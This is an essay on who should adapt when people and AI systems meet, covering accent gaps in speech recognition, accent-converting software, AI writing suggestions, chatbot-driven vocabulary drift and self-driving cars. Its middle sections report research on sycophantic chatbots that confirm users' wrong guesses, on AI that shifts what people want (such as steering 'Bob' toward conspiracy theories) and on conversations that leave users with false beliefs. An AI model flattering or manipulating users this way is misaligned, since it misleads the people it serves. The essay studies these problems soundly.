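If someone says "turn the bedroom light on" and the transcript reads "turn the bathroom light", one word is wrong and one is missing, so the word error rate is 2/5, or 40%. Every word counts equally, so leaving out "the" would raise the rate as much as changing "bedroom" to "bathroom".

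In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on speakers in the United States. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, so it is reasonable to expect that the gaps between groups have shrunk too.

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this expectation on 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, it compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent with the most errors. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. One of those was the Vietnamese English set, where even the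 recogniser that did best with that accent had a gap of 10 points.

These figures describe the worst-served accent in each set, so most speakers of minority accents will face smaller gaps. With only 16 recognisers, the statistical test could also miss a gradual improvement. There is stronger evidence that a newer recogniser can be much worse for some people, since error rates for minority accents sometimes rose by as much as 65 points from one generation to the next. Developers may not notice, because they considered accent in only 12 of the 61 evaluations they had published for these systems.

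A speech recogniser can make fewer errors on average than another but have a wider gap between accents. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) tested 14 English accents and found error-rate gaps of more than 10 points between accents for several models. The models consistently made more errors with Singaporean, Chinese, Scottish and Indian speakers, and tended to make fewer with Australian and general American speakers. One model had an average error rate of 11.2%, with a relative difference of 26% between its best and worst accents. Another had a lower average of 9.2%, but a relative difference of 48%.

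Some newer assistants respond to speech directly, so researchers check their answers instead of a transcript. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial models on spoken comprehension questions, using the same texts in different voices. One model answered 93.8% correctly for general American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. The other answered 94.6% and 89.8% correctly. Both models gave nearly twice as many wrong answers to the Mandarin-accented voices.

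Health can also affect how well a machine understands someone. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, used two versions of Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 older adults reading Alexa commands. The error rate averaged about 32% for people with dementia and 12% for those without cognitive impairment. Louder speech and more pausing were associated with fewer errors, but the published estimates imply that loudness helped mainly with the smaller, weaker version.

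The real gap is probably wider. The participants read from a script, and read speech is easier to recognise than spontaneous speech. The researchers also left out two people with dementia who had trouble saying the word that wakes the device, so the error rates exclude the people least able to adapt.

A difference in error rates can cause a bigger difference in effort. Suppose a command works only if the device recognises three key words, and each word fails independently at the average error rate. At a 12% error rate, a command works 68% of the time, so a speaker needs about 1.5 attempts on average. At 32%, it works 31% of the time and takes about 3.2 attempts. The error rate is less than three times as high, but the speaker has to repeat the command between four and five times as often. The burden could be heavier in practice, because a device that misrecognises a word once is likely to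 do so again.

### What speakers say about the effort

Even students with little trouble being understood raised their voices to Siri. People whom devices often misrecognise describe doing much more. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), African American users kept diaries about their experiences with the technology. They felt it had not been made with them in mind, and they changed their speech to get better results.

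Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 people in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and on the Gulf Coast, all speakers of dialects that speech recognisers handle poorly. Most said that voice technology did not account for their cultural background and that they constantly had to adjust to it. They over-pronounced words or switched to a more standard dialect, and had to manage their irritation. Many blamed themselves, even though they knew the system was not designed for people like them.

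The survey had no comparison group of people with standard accents, who may also feel silly shouting at a device, so it can't show how much extra work its respondents do. The error rates make some extra work very likely. The survey also covered regular users of voice technology, so it missed anyone who had given up. In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, one writer says she stopped using Siri because she kept having to adapt her speech. Developers who study only their current customers will underestimate how many people refuse to adapt.

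Unlike Graffiti's users, a speaker with an unfamiliar accent has no chart to learn from and has to guess which part of a sentence went wrong. People who speak their own dialect correctly have made no mistake, so they have no reason to blame themselves. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Seek to Reduce Harm to Multicultural Users of Voice Assistants* reports one modest remedy, which is to have the assistant explain an error without blaming the user.

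### Recognisers that learn unusual speech

Engineers can also adapt the recogniser to people's speech. One method is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) applied it to recognisers for British financial voice assistants. With one model, the average error rate fell from 18.2% to 16.1%, and the gap between the best- and worst-recognised accent groups fell from 2.3 to 1.5 percentage points. With another, the gap fell from 2.7 to 1.7 points while the average hardly changed. Bank customers benefit without doing anything, although other people had to supply the recordings for the training.

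When someone stutters, a speech recogniser may take a pause for the end of a request and cut them off, or write down a repeated syllable as an extra word. Apple used recordings of 91 people who stutter to adjust how long its software waits, how it chooses between possible words, and how it cleans up the transcript. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), removing repetitions and other interruptions from the transcript cut the average error rate from 25.4% to 18.1%. The software adapted, so people didn't have to try to speak fluently. But some people who stutter told Apple's researchers that they would rather not use speech at all, and better recognition may not change that.

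An adjustment made for a whole group will still fit some members badly. A personal voice model learns how one person speaks, but that person usually has to record many phrases first. They do this work at the start so that they have less to do later, much like a Newton owner waiting for the machine to learn their handwriting.

*EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) divides this work between more people. While a deaf or hard-of-hearing person talks, hearing partners correct mistakes in the live captions. The speaker then records a few phrases containing the words that the recogniser got wrong, and the recogniser trains on them. This is shared adaptation because the speaker, the partners and the software all contribute, but the speaker doesn't have to change how they talk.

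For people with dementia, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues propose a similar approach in which a family member checks doubtful transcripts later. Speech changes as dementia progresses, so a recogniser fitted to one person would have to keep learning. Family members would also hear recordings of the person, so the researchers want the user to decide who has access.

### Software that changes a worker's accent

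Accent conversion changes the sound that reaches listeners rather than their listening habits. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Teleperformance, a large call-centre company, was using software from the start-up Sanas to soften Indian workers' accents during calls. The workers talk as usual, and customers hear something closer to an American accent.

When software changes a call-centre worker's accent during a call, neither the worker nor the customer has to change how they speak or listen. Call centres have long trained staff to change their own accents, so for some workers the software removes a tiring part of the job. But it shifts the conversation entirely towards the customer's expectations. People normally get better at understanding an accent as they hear more of it, and these customers miss that practice. If the software fails during a call, the customer hears an unfamiliar voice, and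 the worker has had no reason to practise the accent the customer expected.

A company that measures only customer satisfaction and call length would miss most of what matters to workers. It would also need to ask whether staff can turn off the software that edits their voices, and whether they find it a relief or an insult.

### Suggestions that change a writer's style

People who put on a different accent for a device usually know they are doing it and can stop when they talk to a friend. When people write with AI, their style can change less deliberately. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some of them saw an AI model's suggestions for how to continue as they typed.

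The AI's suggestions saved Americans more effort than they saved Indians, and made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. The model tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. Indian writers accepted a larger share of the suggestions but also had to edit them more, so they were adapting the AI's text to suit themselves while their own writing moved towards its style.

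The writers chose each suggestion only in the narrow sense that they pressed a key to accept it, and someone can accept ten reasonable phrases without deciding to sound American. The experiment compared essays written with and without suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI changed only those essays or whether the Indian writers kept the new style after the suggestions stopped.

An assistant could reduce the problem by following the style of each writer's earlier work. But, like any assistant that relies on old records, it could hold people to a style they wanted to leave behind. It would also do little for someone who had used it from the start, because their earlier work would already contain its suggestions.

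### Chatbot words in human speech

Drift is a change people make unintentionally, and it can continue when no machine is present. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) analysed transcripts of academic talks on YouTube for signs of drift. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, speakers began to use more of the words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous".

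The timing and the choice of words make chatbots a likely cause. But some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped write, so their own vocabulary might not have changed. A later version of the research found a similar pattern in podcasts, where people are less likely to read from a script. Even there, a speaker could have picked up "delve" from colleagues or articles without using a chatbot.

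A few extra uses of "delve" do no obvious harm, and people have always borrowed words from what they read and hear. But unlike deliberate adjustment, this borrowing gets people nothing in return. A woman who flattens her accent for a voice assistant may get her lights turned on, while a lecturer who says "meticulous" more often isn't trying to make a machine understand her.

Deliberate adjustment and drift also call for different measurements. To study deliberate adjustment, researchers can compare how someone talks to a device and to a friend on the same day. That comparison would miss drift if the person had started to talk to both in the same new way. Detecting drift requires samples from before the person began using AI, or a comparison with similar people who don't use it. Non-users who haven't picked up chatbot phrases get harder to find as those phrases spread from one person to another.

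## Autonomy, consent and who should bear the cost

A lecturer who picks up the word "delve" from chatbots never agreed to the change. A woman who flattens her accent for a voice assistant does agree in a sense, but the assistant won't turn on her lights if she doesn't. We can measure what each of them gains or loses, but whether anyone has treated them unfairly is a moral question, and there is a moral case for each of the three designs.

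### Fitting the machine to the person

The simplest argument for following is that the work serves the person's aims. If Ana wants the table in her room by the window, Ben has no right to put it somewhere else because he thinks it would look better there, even if he knows more about furniture.

*Ability-Based Design* (Wobbrock, Kane and colleagues, 2011) proposes that designers of accessible technology start from the abilities a person has rather than the ones they lack. One of its examples is SUPPLE, a program that measures how well someone can point at things on a screen, then rearranges and resizes the controls to suit them. Someone with a severe tremor can't learn to hit a tiny button by trying harder, so a design that waits for them to adapt excludes them.

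The argument applies beyond disability. The *2017 SIGCHI Social Impact Award Talk* (2017) quotes an account of how the US Air Force stopped designing cockpits for an average pilot and began fitting them to individuals. Circumstances can also limit people, as when someone carrying shopping has to use a phone with one hand.

According to slides from a University of Washington course, most systems can't detect how much their users already adapt to them. A maker who relies on the system's records will therefore overlook that effort. Ability-based design needs a good measure of ability, but *Characterizing "Motor Ability" for Ability-Based Design* (2024) finds that its proponents have not yet settled what "ability" means or how to measure it.

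An agent can also follow people by offering settings instead of continuing to learn. A summary by Penn HCI lists letting people see and control any automatic changes as a recommended principle.

All this is a good case for fitting machines to how people move, see and speak, but not to what they believe. Unlike an ability, a belief can be mistaken, and an agent that adapts to a mistaken belief may not be helping the person who holds it.

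### When following becomes flattery

Chatbots often agree with users even when the users are wrong, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed that it could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a person has seen some data d₀, suspects that rule h explains it, and tells a chatbot. The chatbot responds with a new example d₁, chosen to fit h. If the person mistakes this for independent evidence, they update their belief by Bayes' rule:

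$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

Batista and Griffiths prove that if people suggest each rule as often as they believe it, the average belief doesn't move:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

However, individuals become more confident. In an invented example, the true rule allows any of 1,000 sequences of even numbers, and only ten of those rise in steps of two. A hundred people each think there is a 60% chance that the numbers must rise in steps of two, and a 40% chance that any sequence of even numbers is allowed. Sixty people suggest the first rule and 40 suggest the second.

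If the chatbot picks an example to fit each suggestion, the 60 become more than 99% sure of the wrong rule and nearly all the others become sure of the right one, so about 40 people are right, as before. If the chatbot had ignored the suggestions and picked from all 1,000 sequences, about 99 of the 100 would have learned the right rule.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who were given the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers were even. After each of the first two guesses, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

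| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| No rule for choosing, but instructions to praise the person | 11.8% |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. More people dropped out of the random group than any other, but even if all the dropouts had failed, roughly a quarter of the group would have found the rule.

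Contradicting people helped less than ignoring their guesses. This may be because a sequence such as 2-8-14 disproves "rising by two" but still lets someone think the numbers must rise. To avoid flattery, an agent therefore needs to supply evidence that doesn't depend on what the user already thinks, but it doesn't need to be contrary.

The experiment took only about five minutes, and in ordinary use people can check a chatbot's answers elsewhere. Still, it shows that the argument for following people is ambiguous, because following their beliefs can conflict with following their aims. The participants wanted to find the rule, and a chatbot that confirmed their guesses made that harder.

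### When leading changes what a person wants

The case for letting the agent lead is that it may have useful information, as the robot did about the heavy bottle. Good teaching also gives people more choices. In several of the tutoring trials, people could do more without the machine afterwards, and they were still free to ignore what they had learned. People often thank a teacher later for a lesson they resented, but their approval does not by itself prove that the teacher was right.

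Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why it can't be. They let θ, which stands for what the person wants in an assistance game, change over time, including through the AI's own actions. A designer then has to decide which version of the person should judge the result. Three of the options are

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

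The first uses the person's initial preferences throughout, the second uses their preferences at each moment, and the third uses their final preferences.

In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. The first theory scores -100 because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the total becomes positive at the third step. If every step is scored by his final preferences, showing him even one theory is worthwhile, because he is already a believer when he judges it.

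Using his initial preferences would protect this Bob. But if he had started as a believer and later changed his mind, the AI would try to convert him back. Acting on initial preferences can also make a person unhappy. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his original ambition must keep encouraging him even after he has become miserable.

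Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI can do very little. The most cautious is their own proposal, which allows a policy π only if every version of the person that could result would find it at least as good as the AI doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

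A reading lesson might pass this test if the person is glad of it both before and after. The conspiracy theories fail, but so would piano lessons that a child hates now and will love later, because one unwilling version of the person is enough to block them. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same scores can look acceptable when they describe a different situation. Most people would judge the piano lessons and the conspiracy theories differently even if their scores were identical, so the scores alone can't settle which influence is legitimate.

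Records of real conversations also suggest that approval is a poor guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that might give users false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Two of the researchers worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The most common severe cases were those that might give users false beliefs, and they occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

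In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, approval was above average for interactions with moderate or severe risks and for those where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, for example by sending a partner or relative messages it had drafted. Many immediately regretted sending them, and one protested that "it wasn't me".

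Some of that contrast comes from the method, because the classifier often identified the second group by their regret. The first group's ratings are more revealing, since people who have come to believe something false don't know they have anything to complain about.

### Telling teaching from manipulation

If approval can't separate teaching from manipulation, it makes sense to look at how the agent influences the person. Four tests are useful, though each has gaps: whether the agent discloses what it is doing, whether it gives reasons, whether the person can refuse, and whether they can undo the change.

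The machine that steered people's cursors to its own optimum would fail the disclosure test, because nothing on the screen revealed its aim. But telling people only that they are dealing with an AI achieves little. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 801 people imagined being in a dispute in which outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong, then read advice that sided with either them or the outsiders.

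People who received advice that took their side felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. The effect was about as strong when they were told the advice came from an AI as when they were told it came from a person, even though they trusted the AI less. The study had no neutral advice for comparison, so part of the difference may come from the critical advice changing people's minds. Disclosing the agent's aim or bias, such as a tendency to take the user's side, would be more useful than disclosing only that it is an AI.

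An agent's reasons are a better sign that it is teaching if the person can check them. But a flatterer gives reasons too, so it also matters whether the agent would have given the same ones to someone with the opposite view. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a chatbot is likely to agree whether a user asks if films are getting longer or shorter. A developer can test for this by running both versions of a question and comparing the answers.

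People should be able to refuse without giving up too much. Those who carried the table with the fixed version of HERB could refuse its way only by leaving the table where it was. Refusal also gets complicated when people later ask for what they refused. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to reject any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. Whatever the assistant does, it overrides one of her requests. One compromise would be for Alice to agree at the start that she can cancel the rule at any time, with the change taking effect a day later.

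It makes more sense to judge reversibility by whether the old options are still available than by whether the lesson can be undone, since nobody can choose to forget how to read. For most GPT-4o users, the old option was gone once OpenAI withdrew the model. This test misses Bob's case, because he could stop watching conspiracy theories but no longer wants to. The test about reasons is more likely to catch it.

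An agent doesn't have to pass all four tests before every action. Automatic emergency braking gives the driver no reasons and no time to refuse, but it serves an aim the driver already has. The tests matter more when an agent changes what someone believes, wants or does by habit.

### Should both sides meet halfway?

"Alignment" usually means making AI systems act in line with people's aims and values. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews over 400 papers and objects that researchers often treat alignment as a fixed, one-way process. People's values and habits change as they use AI, so a system that fits them today may not fit them in five years. The paper therefore adds a second half, "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. These "humans" include people who don't use AI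 but are affected by it.

Later work develops the same programme. Shen and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, propose a workshop on how people can both engage critically with AI and change alongside it. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) recommends judging the whole course of a collaboration, in which the person and the model both change, and warns that such partnerships create new asymmetries.

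One difficulty is that "aligning humans to AI" covers both learning to spot a chatbot's mistakes, which gives people power over it, and learning only the wording it handles best, which just makes them easier for it to serve. Li and Song argue for mutual adaptation and put a technical limit on how far it can go, but they acknowledge that this limit doesn't settle how much an AI should be allowed to shape people's thinking.

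If a company with millions of users meets each of them "halfway", the users together still do nearly all the work, which raises a question of fairness. Suppose ten million people each spend ten minutes learning to work around a fault. That comes to about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 years of full-time work. Twenty engineers could work on the fault for a year and use only 40,000 hours.

Users should still adapt in some cases. Spending ten minutes to learn a lasting skill may be worthwhile, as it was for many Graffiti users, and only Ana can decide where she wants her table. Some faults are also too expensive to fix. But the maker should have to show that one of these reasons applies, because it can usually spread the cost of a repair over everyone who benefits.

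The average also doesn't show who does the work. An average of ten minutes could mean one minute for nine people in ten and an hour and a half for the tenth. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) discusses the "repair burden", the work of noticing and correcting an AI's failures to do what people need. With speech recognition, much of that burden falls on people whose accents the software handles badly.

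### Cars and the people around them

People who never chose to use automated cars may still have to adapt to them, whereas chatbot users at least chose to use the chatbot. In 2018 a reporter for The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor in a self-driving start-up, whether the cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could if the person was on a crossing. But he said that companies should work with the government to "ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI for the pogo-stick problem.

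In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected angrily that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and were now making everyone else responsible for the cars' shortcomings. Some of his anger was at the idea of "training bystanders", but that was the reporter's paraphrase of Ng. In the words quoted, Ng asked only for lawful and considerate behaviour. That is a smaller demand, though it still makes a car's safety depend partly on strangers.

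In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across an Arizona road at night, away from a crossing. According to a Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times (2018), a preliminary federal report found that the car's sensors had detected her but its software had dismissed the signal as a probable false alarm. The case is a poor argument for changing pedestrians' behavior first, because the car had the information it needed, even though she might have lived if she had used a crossing.

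Ng defended his view by pointing out that people had learned to keep off railway tracks and to drive carefully around school buses. The railway comparison is weak because a train can't steer and runs on its own track, usually well away from pedestrians. Brooks adds that most driverless trains have barriers or staff to keep passengers safe. With school buses, drivers adapt to protect children, whereas Ng was asking the people most at risk to adapt to the vehicle.

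Jaywalking laws are a closer precedent. The historian Peter Norton told Bloomberg that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because carmakers lobbied for it in the 1920s, largely to avoid strict speed limits. This shows that an industry can shift the burden of adapting to a new machine onto pedestrians, but it doesn't show that industries should do this.

Such campaigns may also save lives. The same article credits public-awareness campaigns with helping to cut pedestrian deaths in Germany from over 6,000 in 1970 to under 500 in 2016. Cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved over that period, so it is unclear how much the campaigns contributed.

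Brooks also argued that if governments could change everyone's behaviour, they could prevent most road deaths at once, without automated cars. He noted that drunk driving is already illegal and people still do it. This is a good reason not to rely on pedestrians behaving perfectly, but it doesn't rule out asking for small changes that work. Uber and Waymo told Bloomberg that they aimed to build cars that didn't depend on changing people's behaviour.

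### The cars become more assertive

Waymo's robotaxis were at first so cautious that some pedestrians stepped in front of them as a prank. By 2025 the company had changed how they drove. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports illegal U-turns and cars that sped off as soon as lights turned green. In a passage reprinted by Human Progress, Waymo's Chris Ludwick says that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company had to make them "confidently assertive" to expand in San Francisco.

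In one sense the cars were now following, since they had adopted human drivers' conventions. His colleague David Margines argued that this made them more predictable to other road users. That is plausible, and excessive caution can be a nuisance to pedestrians too. *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* describes someone who plans to cross just behind a passing car, but the driver stops to let them go first and both are delayed.

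Margines also said that driving more like humans had made the cars safer, but SFist (2025) had not seen the data behind this claim. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, he had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and getting passengers to their destinations in reasonable time. He said he had found none, which is hard to reconcile with the illegal U-turns.

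A car that adapts to other drivers may also make pedestrians adapt to it. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, an engineering professor, saw a Waymo creep forward at a crossing before the pedestrian had finished crossing. A human driver might do the same, but the pedestrian still has to decide whether to hurry. One regular passenger told Bindley's newspaper that she now took Waymos downtown, which she had avoided when the cars were less agile. The change gave her better service and the company more business, but people outside the car had to do some of the adjusting.

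Waymo estimates that its cars had spared at least 841 people an injury over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, or about one person for every 320,000 miles. This is a large benefit if the estimate is sound, and some of it probably goes to pedestrians. But the estimate doesn't compare the assertive cars with the cautious ones, so it can't show whether the change in driving style made anyone safer.

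Total injuries can also fall while one group does worse. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 60 people in vehicles and 40 on foot each year, and robotaxis would injure 25 in vehicles and 45 on foot. The total would drop from 100 to 70, but five more pedestrians would be hurt. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may well be safer for both groups, but a city needs separate figures to find out.

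Passengers can avoid self-driving cars by not booking a ride, but pedestrians can't avoid sharing the street with them. Nobody asked pedestrians to approve human drivers either, and requiring everyone's consent would ban all traffic. Public decisions have to replace individual consent, through licences, traffic laws and officials whom voters can remove. The history of jaywalking suggests that the companies that stand to gain may have the most influence over those decisions.

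A city could apply Carroll and colleagues' cautious test to groups of people instead of versions of one person. It would approve a change in how the cars drive only if passengers, other drivers and pedestrians were all at least as well off as before. As with the piano lessons, one group's small loss could block a change that saved many lives. The city might instead accept such a loss if the company made up for it, perhaps by paying for safer crossings. Under either rule, the company would have to report pedestrian injuries and near misses separately, before and after each change.
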